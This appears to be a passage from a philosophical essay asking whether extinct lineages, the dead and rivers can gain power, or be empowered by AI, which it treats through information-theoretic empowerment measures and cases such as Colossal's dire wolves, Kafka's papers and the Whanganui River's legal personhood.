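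An AI with the instruction "empower the Florida panther" would therefore need to know which row of the table to act on. Preserving purity would have meant leaving the panthers alone, and they would probably have died out. Releasing the Texas pumas was better by the other three rows, but none of those rows describes a choice that the lineage itself became able to make. The people who wrote the plan chose the pumas, and Florida's climate, prey and roads will affect which of their descendants breed.

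### Species with no members left

In April 2025, the biotechnology company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out some 12,000 years ago. It had recovered DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old skull, as Scientific American reported. Its scientists then edited the genes of grey wolf cells and used cloning to produce three pups. The company's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, later called the pups "grey wolves with 20 edits" in an interview quoted in Boing Boing's *Colossal exaggeration scientist admits dire wolves are just big gray wolves* (2025). She added that nobody can bring back something identical to an extinct species. Colossal estimates that grey wolves and dire wolves share 99.5% of their DNA. A wolf's genome has about 2.4 billion letters, so the other 0.5% would come to roughly 12 million differences.

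Colossal's use of the name "dire wolf" depends on classifying species by appearance, as Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* explains. This treats the dire wolf as a class, which can have new members after a gap of any length. In *IUCN SSC Alignment*, a defence of the project, the company calls the pups "proxy dire wolves". The canid specialists of the International Union for Conservation of Nature reject both descriptions in *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025). They say there is no evidence that the pups look different from grey wolves or resemble dire wolves, so the pups seem to fail even the test of appearance. They add that knowledge of the dire wolf's behaviour and ecology is inherently limited, and that the mammoths and giant ground sloths it preyed on are extinct.

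Better technology could in principle produce an exact copy of a dire wolf. On the class view, the dire wolf would then exist again, but a class does nothing, so it would have no power to regain. On the lineage view, the species is something that might have power, but the copies would not belong to it. They would be a new branch of the grey wolf lineage, and the last real dire wolves would still have no descendants. Philip Seddon, a zoologist who chaired the conservation union's working group on de-extinction, took a similar view of the actual pups, telling the Science Media Centre that they are genetically modified wolves and that "for now extinction really is forever".

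The copies would have a causal link to dire wolves, because the scientists worked from real dire wolf DNA, but the link is weak. Someone who reads a dead woman's diary and copies her habits does not become her descendant. The case is harder if a laboratory clones an animal from living cells frozen before its species died out. Living material would then connect the clone to the old population, and it would be reasonable to say that the lineage had paused, like the wildflower in the freezer. Dire wolves left bones and teeth but no living cells.

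Without any such link, an AI has nothing to improve. An extinct lineage has no members whose options could increase. Its heritability is undefined, because the formula divides one variance by another and no animals are left to vary. The panthers had a low chance of surviving the next century, whereas an extinct lineage has already died out. The three pups, however, can gain power, whatever species they belong to. People feed them by hand in a large enclosure, and a bigger one with prey to hunt would give them more options.

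## Whether the dead can gain or lose power

The dead once had power, whereas an extinct lineage may never have had any. A woman who died last year had options while she lived, and goals that made some of those options matter to her. She now lacks continuing agency, the third thing that premise 2 requires. Whether she can still gain or lose power therefore depends on when she has to act, and when the effects have to occur, for the power to count as hers.

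### Acts after death

The dead woman has no power through anything she does now. The only act we could list for her is lying still, so her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0, or undefined if we don't count lying still as an act. The prisoner in her cell also had zero empowerment, but someone could give her more options by unlocking the door. Nothing we do to the dead woman's surroundings gives her a second act, because she can't use a bigger house or a better lawyer. An AI simulation of her might have options, but it is doubtful that they would be hers.

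Empowerment researchers come close to defining death as the loss of empowerment. Salge and colleagues write that "vanishing empowerment is equivalent to the agent's death", and add that an agent that maximises its own empowerment will therefore avoid dying. But a prisoner can lose empowerment and still be alive, so the two are not equivalent. It does seem right that the dead have no empowerment, so an AI devoted to people's empowerment would work hard to keep them alive but could do nothing to increase what they can do after death.

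Cannell's claim in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that empowerment must fade as death approaches is less certain. A woman who signs a will on her last afternoon may decide who lives in her house for the next forty years. The original definition measures an agent's effects on its own sensors, so the will gives her no power, because she will never see who moves in. Cannell prefers to measure effects on the state of the world, for a reason unrelated to death. An agent in front of a mirror has a lot of influence over what it sees but very little over anything else. By his preferred measure, the dying woman can have as much power over the house as she had at forty.

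### A will as a channel

Suppose she can leave the house to any one of eight heirs, among them her niece and a hospital. Her action is the name she writes in the will, and the outcome is who owns the house a year after her death. Her executors, who carry out the will, give the house to the wrong heir with probability *e*, and each of the seven wrong heirs is equally likely to get it.

If she is equally likely to write any of the eight names, each heir is equally likely to end up with the house, which makes 3 bits of uncertainty. Someone who has read the will is still unsure whether the executors will make a mistake, and that uncertainty is H(*e*). When they do make one, which happens a fraction *e* of the time, there are seven heirs it could favour, which adds *e* log₂ 7. So

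Capacity = 3 − H(*e*) − *e* log₂ 7.

No other way of choosing among the names does better, because the executors treat all eight names the same way. The last column below gives her goal-attainment power, with each heir's ownership as a possible goal, ζ = 2 and no discount.

| Chance of the wrong heir | Empowerment | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| 0.1 | 2.25 bits | 2.70 bits |
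| 0.5 | 0.60 bits | 1 bit |
| 7/8 | 0 bits | −3 bits |
| 1 | 0.19 bits | −2.61 bits |

Executors who get half of all wills right leave her with a fifth of the maximum empowerment, because a house that reaches the niece by mistake can't be told apart from one that reaches her on purpose. If they get seven out of eight wills wrong, the name in the will makes no difference. Executors who never give the house to the named heir give her back a little power on both measures. If she knows their habit, she can keep the house from a nephew she dislikes by leaving it to him. She can also name anyone except her niece, which gives the niece one chance in seven instead of one in eight.

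Reliable executors therefore empower people while they are alive, even though the effects come after their deaths. Cutting the error rate from 0.5 to 0.1 gives another 1.65 bits to every living person with a choice like this one. This includes people who never make a will, because capacity measures what they could do.

### Honouring a will already made

Now suppose that she named the hospital before she died, and that her executor hands it the keys. Whether she had any power over the outcome depends on what he would have done if she had named someone else.

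If he is conscientious and would have followed any of the eight wills, she had 3 bits. If he sits on the hospital's board and meant to give it the house whatever she wrote, she had none. If he approves only of gifts to hospitals, he might have drawn lots among all eight heirs had she named anyone but the hospital. She could then choose only between the hospital for certain and a random draw, which gave her 0.72 bits.

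The executor does the same thing in each case, and her wish comes true both times. The handover by itself therefore satisfies a wish without adding to her power, like the son's planting of his late father's orchard. Only the executor's general reliability, meaning what he would do across all the wills she might have written, affects her capacity. She has also already made her choice, so even if he becomes more reliable the next morning, she can't write another will to take advantage of it.

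His act may still help the living. Other people in the town may trust executors more when they see him stay loyal to a client who could never have complained. If his example also makes other executors more careful, those people gain power over what happens to their houses, but otherwise they only believe they have more.

### The missing subject

Philosophers have long debated the related question of whether events after a person's death can harm that person. Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it has not come, and when it comes we no longer exist. The same reasoning seems to apply to everything that happens after death. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, calls this the Problem of the Missing Subject. He identifies the principle behind it as the Existence Requirement, which says that an event is intrinsically bad for someone at a certain time only if that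 person exists at that time.

He limits the principle to what is *intrinsically* bad because causes and victims can be separated in time. If a company dumps toxic waste near a house where a child will be born two years later, the dumping may harm the child even though the child did not yet exist.

Because of this limit, the Existence Requirement doesn't supply the argument premise 2 needed, that an agent must exist at the time of the outcome. The requirement is about suffering something bad, but power is about causing things to happen, and a person can cause events that she does not live to see. An Epicurean can consistently say that nothing in the year after the testator's death is good or bad for her and that she decided who would own her house that year. So premise 2 is right to require that an agent exist, but only until the agent's last act.

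Whether a broken will harms her is harder to settle. David Boonin's book *Dead Wrong* (2019) defends the view that it can. Timmerman (2022), in *David Boonin*, a review of the book, lays out the main argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. One person's act can harm another in a way the other never feels.
2. If that is possible, then frustrating someone's desire harms them.
3. If frustrating a desire harms the person who has it, an act can harm someone who is already dead.

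In the example for step 1, Carol secretly cheats on Bob, who wants a faithful partner and never learns that he doesn't have one. Most people think this makes his life go worse. Step 3 relies on the fact that people want things to happen after they die. The painter Clyfford Still worked for most of his life to have his art kept together in one museum, or else locked away from the public. Such a museum opened about thirty years after he died. On Boonin's view, its opening was good for Still, and selling the roughly 2,400 works around the world would have harmed him.

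Ernest Partridge (1981) and Joan Callahan (1987) deny that posthumous harm is possible. According to Heathwood, both think the missing subject is a real obstacle and hold that an event can be good or bad for a person only if it affects that person's experience, which rules out step 1. Partridge still accepts that we can *wrong* the dead, for example by breaking a promise to them. His position is understandable, because a promise can bind someone even if breaking it would make no one worse off.

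### The ante-mortem person

If Boonin is right that a broken will harms the testator, she must suffer the harm at some time, but it is not obvious when. George Pitcher proposed an answer in 1984, which Hauskeller (2017) explains and criticises in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*. Pitcher distinguishes the post-mortem person, who is dead, from the ante-mortem person, who was once alive. He holds that the victim is the ante-mortem person, who suffers the harm while she is alive.

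Pitcher's example is the philosopher George Berkeley, whose son William died at 14. Suppose William had a genetic condition that made an early death certain. Because Berkeley loved his son, having a son who was going to die young was a misfortune for Berkeley, whether or not he knew about it. According to Pitcher, Berkeley would have suffered the same misfortune while alive even if he had died before William, because it would still have been true that William was going to die young.

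Joel Feinberg adopted the same view in the same year. In the 1970s he had said that the victims of posthumous harm are the dead person's interests, which can outlast the person. Heathwood notes that he gave this up because it treated interests "as if each interest were a little person in its own right".

Pitcher and Feinberg deny that their view of posthumous harm requires backward causation, even though an executor who burns a will in March seems to injure a woman who died in February. They argue that the later event makes something true about the earlier time without causing anything in it. Pitcher says that if the world had blown up during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, Reagan would already have been the penultimate president while he was in office. Similarly, whether a cigarette is a woman's last depends on whether she ever smokes again. If she lights another five years later,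 that makes it true that the earlier one was not her last, but it does not cause anything in the past.

Callahan objected that a negligent undertaker would then deserve blame before he had done anything wrong, because the harm would come first. But we can blame him only once he has acted, even if the harm he does occurs earlier.

Hauskeller has a better objection. He argues that while Reagan is in office, it is still open whether there will be another president after the next one, so it can't yet be true that Reagan is the penultimate president. If the future is open, there is no fact during the testator's life about whether her executor will burn the will, and so nothing to harm her then. The harm would have to be added to her life later, which is backward causation after all.

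Boonin avoids this problem. He rejects the details of Pitcher's and Feinberg's account but agrees that the person who was once alive is the victim. According to Timmerman, Boonin shows that his argument works on any combination of views about whether the future is real and when statements about it become true. Some critics say that frustrating a desire must obey the same laws as physical causes. Boonin answers that Carol frustrates Bob's desire at the moment she cheats, however far away he is, and that no physical cause can travel that fast. Timmerman thinks this is a good reply but adds that it could equally count against the idea that frustrated desires harm people.

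Reviewers disagree about how many people the book should persuade. Timmerman thinks the main argument will persuade only those who already find its starting judgments plausible. Chan (2023), in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, thinks even people who reject steps 1 and 2 will find the conclusion hard to resist. For example, someone who holds that honesty in a relationship is good for a person regardless of what that person wants could still conclude that posthumous harm is possible. She also imagines someone who thinks breaking a promise is wrong even when it harms no one. But this person can agree with Partridge that we wrong the dead without harming them, so the example supports the claim that we have duties to the dead rather than the claim that posthumous harm is possible.

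### Power is not the absence of harm

The concept of the ante-mortem person also helps explain whose power a will expresses. It is the power of the living woman who signed it. This case does not even appear to involve backward causation, because her signature affects what happens to the house later.

A version of Pitcher's puzzle returns when someone improves the executors after her death but before they act. Suppose that on the day she signed, there was an even chance that a court would later appoint a careful executor, who follows every will, or a careless one, who draws lots. Her overall risk of the wrong heir was 7/16, which gives 0.78 bits. She dies, and the court appoints the careful executor. A follower of Pitcher might say that the appointment made it true that she had 3 bits all along.

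Hauskeller's objection is stronger here than it was against harm, because the formula allows for an open future. It uses the probability of each outcome given the state of the world when she acts, so her capacity when she signed was 0.78 bits, and the appointment doesn't change that. If the state of the world that day had already settled who the court would choose, she had 3 bits from the start, and the appointment only let people find out. An AI could be credited with raising her power only if that power were measured with hindsight, by comparing the history in which the court appoints the careful executor with the history in which it doesn't. This definition of empowering someone is possible but narrow, since it covers only instructions that nobody has yet carried out and would not apply to a woman whose house changed hands in 1850.

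Power and harm also have different conditions. On Boonin's account and Pitcher's, harm needs a desire that something thwarts. Power over an outcome needs a possible choice that would have made a difference. A person can have either without the other:

| Case | Does a later event thwart a desire? | Power over the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A dying father hopes that his son will live long, and the son dies young | Yes | None, if nothing he could do would help |
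| A woman doesn't care which of eight heirs gets her house, and her executors draw lots | No | None, though reliable executors would have given her 3 bits |
| The executor on the hospital's board gives the house to the hospital, as the will asks | No | None |
| Executors who are right nine times in ten make a mistake with her will | Yes | 2.25 bits |

The last case is perhaps the most useful. The mistake is bad luck for her, and on the desire account it harms her, but it does not show that she lacked power, just as an occasional miss does not show that an archer lacks skill.

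Time also affects power and harm differently. Hauskeller imagines a philosopher whose masterpiece is destroyed soon after his death, so that on Pitcher's view his life turns out to have been worse than it seemed. Two centuries later someone publishes a secret copy and he becomes famous, which means his life was good after all. Then the world forgets him again, and the value of his life falls. Hauskeller finds it hard to accept that a life could keep changing its value like this. Power doesn't change in this way, because it is always measured relative to a time horizon. The philosopher may have had a lot of influence over what people would read in 200 years and none over what they would read in 1,000.

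Changes of mind cause more trouble for the desire account. Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old boy who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. By then he hates roller coasters, and hardly anyone thinks it would be bad for him to stay at home. So it seems harmless to frustrate a desire that someone no longer has, and the dead no longer have any desires. Those who think the dead can be harmed usually answer that some desires are not conditional on the person still having them later. People who want to be cremated, for example, don't want it only if they will still want it when the time comes. But Heathwood points out that the boy might have insisted that he should ride at fifty whatever he wanted by then, and it still seems harmless to let him stay at home.

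In terms of power, there is a reason to treat the boy and the dead differently. If his parents could bind him to the roller coaster at fifty, they would be taking an option away from the man he had become. A dead woman has no later self whose options her will could take away, but her control of the house limits the options of the people who live in it.

### Kafka's instruction

Franz Kafka died in 1924. His friend Max Brod went through his desk and found two undated notes that Kafka had written to him but never sent. In one, Kafka asked Brod to burn all his papers unread. In the other, which Brod thought was earlier, Kafka exempted a few published works and asked him to burn everything else. Brod published the papers instead, including *The Trial* and *The Castle*.

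*The Betrayed(?) Wills of Kafka and Brod* (Cohen, 2015) recounts Brod's reasons for not burning Kafka's papers as Kafka had asked. The main one was that Kafka had once told him about the request, and Brod had said he would refuse. Brod added that Kafka should have appointed another executor if he had really meant it. He also thought that Kafka had written the notes when he was most self-critical, and that his outlook had become much happier in his last year. Finally, Brod said that the papers' literary value would have decided him even if he had not objected to the instruction.

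That last remark suggests that Brod would have published whatever Kafka wrote in the notes. If so, the capacity from the notes to the fate of the papers was zero, just as if the executor had been on the hospital's board. But Kafka could also act without Brod. According to Literary Hub's *Kafka's Last Wish, Brod's First Betrayal*, his companion Dora Diamant burned some of his writings in front of him in his last months because he wanted her to. For any three manuscripts in his desk, he could have decided separately whether to burn or keep each one, which gives eight possible results, or 3 bits.

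So Brod's refusal left Kafka other ways to have his papers destroyed, and because Brod announced it, Kafka knew he could not rely on him. A friend who promised to burn everything but secretly intended to publish would have undermined Kafka's power more, since Kafka would have had no reason to burn the papers himself. The timing of Brod's refusal therefore matters a great deal for power, but much less for harm, which on the desire account depends on what Kafka really wanted.

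What Kafka wanted is still disputed. Cohen argues that Kafka knowingly chose the one man likely to disobey him, and that the instruction let him write freely because he could tell himself nobody would read the result. On that reading, Brod carried out Kafka's true wish, and Kafka exercised power by choosing him. This interpretation would be hard to disprove even if it were false, because almost any disobedient executor could say the same of his client. Kafka may simply not have got round to burning the papers, which would explain the unsent notes equally well.

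The novelist Milan Kundera complained that Max Brod, by publishing Kafka's work against his wishes, had created "the model for disobedience to dead friends". Kundera admitted that he too would have published the unfinished novels, but he would have acknowledged that he was breaking a moral law. His complaint is partly about whether writers can rely on their executors. If executors learn from Brod that great literature excuses disobedience, living writers lose some control over their drafts, although Kafka's own control has not changed.

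Brod took more care over his own estate. He had studied law, and he consulted lawyers and left several wills and letters giving Kafka's manuscripts to his secretary. In 1974 a court in Tel Aviv decided that she could treat them as her own during her lifetime. In 2012, after her death, another court there decided that the gift had never taken effect and that the manuscripts should go to the national library in Jerusalem. There is some chance of error even when a testator is careful and has good lawyers.

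### Unspoken wishes and changed circumstances

Sometimes the dead leave no instructions. In the late eighteenth century the cemeteries of Paris overflowed, and the authorities moved the bones to underground quarries, where tourists now file past them. Chan thinks it plausible that the dead would not have wanted this, but that is a weaker claim than saying they actually wanted it not to happen. A Parisian baker who never thought about tourists had no desire that the display could frustrate. Even if he had wanted not to be displayed, he had no power over the display unless he could have done something that would have prevented it.

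An heir might work out from a dead aunt's letters that she would have hated a grand funeral, and so arrange a small one. Different letters would have led to a different funeral, so objectively the aunt had some empowerment over the event, although she didn't know the letters would have this effect when she wrote them. If the heir had relied only on the fact that most people of the aunt's age prefer small funerals, nothing the aunt did would have made a difference. She would then have had no empowerment, even if the heir had guessed her wish correctly.

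Legal formalities can have the opposite effect, by depriving a clearly expressed wish of legal force. Cohen describes an Israeli case in which a woman left unsigned, undated notes, one of which said that her abusive husband should not inherit from her. Most of the judges accepted that the note was genuine and showed what she wanted, but they ruled that it was not a will, and her husband inherited. If a signature and a date would have been enough, she could have disinherited him but may not have known how. Formal rules make the outcome more predictable for people who know them, but in practice they take power from people who don't.

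A wish can also fail because circumstances change. Suppose that the eight possible heirs are all charities, that the executors never make mistakes, and that three of the charities close before the testator dies. If a gift to any of those three goes to her next of kin instead, there are six possible outcomes and her capacity falls from 3 bits to log₂ 6 = 2.58. Her wish fails completely if she named one of the three, even though her capacity has fallen by only 0.42 bits. A court might redirect each failed gift to a different charity of a similar kind. There would then be eight possible outcomes again and her capacity would return to 3 bits, but part of the credit for where the money goes would belong to the judge who decided what counts as similar.

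### Limits on the dead

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson argued that the dead should have no say. He begins from the claim that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning they may use it and enjoy its produce during their lives. The dead, he says, have "neither powers nor rights over it". When a man dies, his land returns to society. His heirs receive it only because society has made a law giving it to them, and it could have made a different one.

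He then applies the principle to whole generations. He uses a French table of deaths to calculate that half of the adults alive at any moment will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounds to 19 years. After that, the people who agreed to a public debt or a constitution are no longer the majority, so he concludes that it should lapse. He answers the objection that the living can always repeal a law they dislike by arguing that factions, bribery and unequal representation make repeal much harder than it sounds.

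In an 1824 letter to John Cartwright, Jefferson gave a more philosophical reason. He wrote that rights and powers can belong only to persons, and that "the dead are not even things", because the matter of their bodies has gone into other animals, plants and minerals. This is close to the Epicurean argument, and it works well against the idea that the dead hold a power now, but it doesn't show that a man who tied up his estate in 1700 had no power over who would farm it in 1780.

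Jefferson's 1789 letter makes sense only if he accepted that the instructions of the dead can still have effects. He thinks a legislature may undo arrangements such as gifts of land to the church in perpetuity and requirements that land pass down a fixed line of heirs. If dead owners' instructions had no effect, nobody would need to undo these arrangements. He also accepts that people can enforce a law beyond its natural term, but calls this "an act of force, and not of right".

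Courts in common-law countries reached a less drastic compromise, the rule against perpetuities. In its traditional form, the rule voids a gift that depends on a future event unless it is certain from the start that the event will either happen or become impossible within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the gift took effect. A woman may leave her house to the first of her grandchildren to reach the age of 21, because all her children will have been born by the time she dies, and any grandchild who reaches 21 will do so within 21 years of that parent's death (allowing for pregnancy). A gift to the first grandchild to become a doctor would be void, because a grandchild born after her death might qualify more than 21 years after everyone alive at her death had died. Some jurisdictions have since relaxed or abolished the rule.

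The rule limits how far into the future a testator's power extends, and for good reason. Suppose a will could restrict a house to one of eight possible uses for a hundred years. The testator would have 3 bits of control over its use in the ninetieth year, and the people living there that year would have none. If the condition lapsed after Jefferson's 19 years, the occupants would have those 3 bits. The dead already outnumber the living, and without a limit their conditions would keep accumulating.

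A sceptic could object that neither Jefferson's proposal nor the rule restrains the dead, since nothing can restrain someone who no longer acts. This is true, and it fits the calculation. The rule takes effect while the client is alive, when her lawyer tells her that the clause about the doctor has to be removed.

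## Power held through guardians, executors and AI delegates

An executor can carry out choices that a person made while alive, but a river has never made any, so whoever acts for it must get their authority from somewhere else. *Ecological Personhood* (Brito Vieira and Fleming, 2025) looks for that authority in the work of the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. It argues that rivers, mountains and forests can speak and act through authorised representatives, much as states and young children do. This is a promising reply to the incoherence objection, because its defenders can accept that a river has no options or goals of its own and still hold that someone can empower it.

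### Hobbes on bridges and idols

In Hobbes's theory, a person is anyone or anything we attribute words and actions to. A woman who argues her own case in court is a "natural" person, and if a lawyer argues it for her, she is an "artificial" one. If she hired the lawyer, he represents her "truly". If she is unconscious and a judge appoints him, he represents her "by fiction", because his acts count as hers though she did not authorise them. The judge supervises him and can remove him.

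Hobbes thought that inanimate things could have representatives. The owner of a bridge can appoint an overseer, and the bridge can then borrow money for repairs, charge tolls and take trespassers to court. This was less strange in his day than it sounds now, because medieval brotherhoods had run bridges as corporations. He also accepted that heathen gods, which he considered figments of the brain, had owned property through state-appointed officers. On this theory, a river doesn't need beliefs or desires to be represented, since a bridge has none. But it can't use its rights without a representative.

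Under this theory, a heathen god could have a legal position but no control over its land. Hobbes thought the god was nothing at all, so its officers had the control. Rights and debts stayed attached to the god's position when one officer replaced another. This is empowerment in the older, legal sense, which the incoherence objection does not dispute, so an objector could accept everything Hobbes wrote about bridges.

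Brito Vieira and Fleming want rivers to have more than a legal position. They want representatives to serve the river and not the people who appointed them, so they reject the company as a model, because its directors answer to its owners. Guardianship is closer to what a river needs, but they think it also differs. A river's interests involve many human and nonhuman parts, extend over geological time, and are harder for people to identify with than a child's. People also depend on the river, whereas a guardian need not depend on a ward.

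The most important difference between a river and a human ward is that a river doesn't form preferences. A ward can often tell her guardian what she wants, and can hold him to account if she recovers or grows up, but a river can do neither. Brito Vieira and Fleming accept that this can leave "no reliable check on representation", and they look to other people to provide one.

### The Whanganui River

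New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled the historical claims of Whanganui Iwi, a Māori tribal group, over the Whanganui River and made the river a legal person called Te Awa Tupua. Two people share the office of Te Pou Tupua, the river's "human face". The iwi (tribes) with interests in the river nominate one, and a government minister nominates the other. The two office holders must act in the river's interests. They can sign agreements, bring lawsuits and manage a fund that began with NZ$30 million.

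The Act transferred the Crown's parts of the riverbed to Te Awa Tupua, and people who want to use those parts may need consent from the office held by its two representatives. The representatives can't sell or mortgage this land, but they can lease it for less than 35 years. Where the bed lies in a national park or reserve, the authorities that already managed it still do.

They have far less say over the water. Nobody needs their consent to take it, divert it or discharge waste into it, although officials deciding on a permit may treat them as an affected party. Permits that existed before the settlement remain valid. According to the NZ Herald, the first practical tests of the law concerned removing power lines across the river and changing the permit for a cycle bridge.

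Suppose someone asks to build a jetty on a part of the bed the office controls. The two representatives can agree or refuse, so together they have 1 bit of empowerment over whether the jetty goes up. If each can block it, and each thinks the other is equally likely to vote either way, one representative acting alone has 0.32 bits. If a farmer asks to take water from a tributary, the representatives have no empowerment over the result unless the officials would listen to them.

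None of these figures measures anything the river does. The settlement mainly gave power to the iwi, since the Crown used to control its parts of the riverbed and now shares that control with the iwi's nominee. That was largely its purpose. Brito Vieira and Fleming describe the river's personhood as a way of redressing breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown.

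Whanganui Iwi could reply that the people and the river should not be separated in this way. One of the values that the Act recognises is "I am the River and the River is me", and another describes Te Awa Tupua as made up of many elements and communities. If the people are part of the river, then their gain is also the river's gain, and the river has options because some of its parts can deliberate. This position is coherent, and it resembles the reading of the toy river that counted the gate operator as part of the agent. But it does not resolve the objector's doubt about whether water, bed and banks can have power apart from anybody who lives beside them.

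It also makes it harder to tell when the representatives have gone wrong. The Act defines the river's health and well-being to include economic health, so a riverside hotel that brought jobs to the valley could reasonably be said to serve the river, even if it did nothing for the water.

### Water that a guardian can sell

The Victorian Environmental Water Holder, a public body set up in 2011 in the Australian state of Victoria, owns rights to a share of the water in the state's reservoirs. It decides each year how much to release for rivers and wetlands, how much to keep for later and how much to sell, but it does not speak in any river's name. In announcing its plan for 2026–27, it described its role as that of an "accountable, independent guardian" (Victorian Environmental Water Holder, 2026).

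The Victorian Environmental Water Holder's *Annual Report 2024-25* records deliveries of 948,047 megalitres (a megalitre is a million litres) to 168 stretches of river and wetlands. Most of that water belonged to other public holders. The Victorian holder's own share was 175,902 megalitres, a little under a fifth, according to *Reflections*, its review of the same year.

The Victorian Environmental Water Holder's *Corporate Plan 2026-27 to 2029-30* gives its recent sales. The last column divides the revenue by the volume.

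| Year to 30 June | Volume sold (megalitres) | Revenue (A$) | Average price per megalitre (A$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 45,000 | 655,000 | 15 |
| 2024 | 35,978 | 829,000 | 23 |
| 2025 | 35,086 | 5,200,000 | 148 |
| 2026 (forecast in March) | 10,000 | 4,641,000 | 464 |

A river's managers can sell some of its water without betraying the river. They expect to use less water in a drought, when they aim only to preserve refuges for plants and animals, than in an average or wet year, when more water helps fish and birds breed and move around. Selling water they don't need one year can pay for pumping or water purchases in another. For 2025–26, the Victorian Environmental Water Holder (2025) capped sales in the three main trading systems at 17,000 megalitres and allowed them only if there was enough water for foreseeable environmental needs.

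The arrangement does give the managers a financial reason to judge that a river needs a little less water, because water is worth most when it is scarce and the body increasingly relies on sales to pay its costs. Under the corporate plan, the state's main contribution will fall from A$7.1 million in 2025–26 to A$4.9 million in 2026–27, when total spending will be A$11.6 million. The body's cash reserve, which comes entirely from trading, would shrink from A$11.1 million to A$0.5 million by mid-2030. None of this is evidence that the managers have sold water a river needed.

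### Whose power grows?

A water manager whose valve has four settings, each producing a different river level, has 2 bits of empowerment, like the gate operator on the toy river. He has the same 2 bits whether he sets the valve to benefit the river or his brother's rice farm. If a legislature transfers the valve from a farmer to a guardian, the 2 bits move from one human to another. The river may be much healthier afterwards, but its own empowerment does not change.

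Yet there is a clear difference between a guardian who responds to the river and one who responds to his brother. To credit the river with any part of what its guardian does, we should at least require two things:

- *Dependence*: the representative's choices depend on something about the represented party that the representative did not choose.
- *Correction*: other people can notice and reverse departures from it.

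We can use the same mathematics as before to measure how much the guardian's decision depends on the river's condition. Suppose the river is equally likely to be in each of four conditions, and each calls for a different valve setting. If the guardian always picks the right setting, 2 bits pass from the river's condition to his decision. If he always picks the setting his brother likes, whatever the river's condition, no bits pass. If he picks wrongly 40% of the time, choosing at random among the three wrong settings, 0.40 bits pass. An inspector who corrects three quarters of these mistakes would raise this to 1.37 bits.

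Correction therefore matters partly because it improves dependence, but it is less clear that it matters in its own right. An executor who would faithfully carry out any will gives a testator full control over her house, even if no court could hold him to account. Many people would say that a slave with an indulgent master has no real power of her own, because it rests on his goodwill. That seems right, since he could interfere with her tomorrow. The same objection is less persuasive for a testator who has already made her only choice. For her, correction is better understood as protection against a disloyal executor.

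Dependence and correction together are still not enough for power. A thermostat switches the heating on according to a room's temperature, which the thermostat did not choose, and the owner can have it repaired when it goes wrong. But the room has no power over the heating, because it does not set its temperature in order to get warmer. The two conditions can distinguish a faithful representative from an unfaithful one, but the represented party has power only if the representative responds to something that party *does*, and would do differently if the results were different.

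### A company, an infant, a river and a testator

A company can meet all these requirements, although it acts only through people. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain why in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose three directors agree they should repair a factory only if it is unsafe and the company can afford the work. The first thinks both are true. The second thinks the factory is unsafe but the repairs are too expensive, and the third thinks the repairs are affordable but the factory is safe. Most of the directors believe the factory is unsafe, and most believe the repairs are affordable, yet two of the three oppose the repairs.

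If the directors followed the majority on every question, the company would contradict itself. It needs a rule, such as voting on the reasons and accepting whatever follows from them. Under that rule, the company repairs the factory although most of its directors opposed the repair. Its decision depends on a procedure as well as on what the directors want, and shareholders or courts can step in if the directors ignore it. A company whose single owner decides everything has the same legal powers, but she has only her own wishes to represent, so the power is hers.

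An infant can't appoint a guardian or understand what one does, but if her parents come when she cries, she has some influence over when she eats. As she learns that crying works, she will start to do it on purpose. She has no such influence over a guardian who manages the money her grandmother left her. He can still empower her, because she will have more options at 20 if he invests the money well. She can also take over from him then, and perhaps sue him. A river won't grow into something that can make choices, so a guardian who improves its condition isn't giving it options to use later.

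An executor carries out a will, which the testator wrote to bring about particular results. Heirs can take a careless executor to court, where a judge can compare what he did with what the testator wrote. This is why representation works much better for the dead than for rivers, even though the dead are less active.

Decisions about a river can depend on the river's condition. Victoria's planners prepare different water releases for drought, dry, average and wet conditions, and adjust them during the year as conditions change. The releases therefore depend partly on how dry the wetlands are, which the planners did not choose. But the wetlands did not dry out in order to influence the planners, so the river is in the same position as the room with the thermostat.

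Brito Vieira and Fleming would dispute part of even this limited success. They hold that representation partly creates a river's interests, because people reasonably disagree about what would count as flourishing. To that extent, the representatives choose the standard that is supposed to guide them. They reply that a river's need to survive, and the visible signs of its condition, rule out the worst misrepresentations. That is a fair answer to the question of whether to poison the river, but it helps much less with a choice between more fish and more wetland birds.

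Pursuing other interests in a river's name, as some representatives do, has been called "ventriloquism". The nature writer Robert Macfarlane shares this worry. Gordon reports in *How Recognizing the Life of Rivers Could Transform the Law* that Macfarlane suspects river-rights laws will only produce human proxies who put words in a river's mouth.

In 2017 a court in the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges a legal person. The court chose the head of the state's civil service as the river's main representative, though she was also responsible for industrial licensing and waste management. She would choose the local people who were meant to oversee her work. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months. Brito Vieira and Fleming conclude that a river needs several groups of representatives who can check one another. Such checks help if the groups don't all want the same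 thing from the river.

### AI systems that speak for rivers

An AI delegate for a river could be a controller that reads gauges and opens valves to meet targets people have written down, such as a minimum level of oxygen. This works like an elaborate thermostat, and anyone with a second gauge can check its work. The delegate could also be a language model that generates statements about what the river wants. The model has no text from the river itself, so it has to rely on what people have written about rivers and what its operator tells it.

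A simple test of a delegate of the second kind has two steps. The tester first gives it readings from a river in a very different condition, without changing its instructions. The tester then keeps the readings the same and rewrites the instructions, so that a model previously told to speak as an ancient spirit now speaks as a partner in regional development. If its demands change with the instructions but hardly at all with the readings, it is expressing the operator's wishes rather than responding to the river. Passing the test would show that the delegate is sensitive to the river, as a good human guardian is, but not that the river wants anything.

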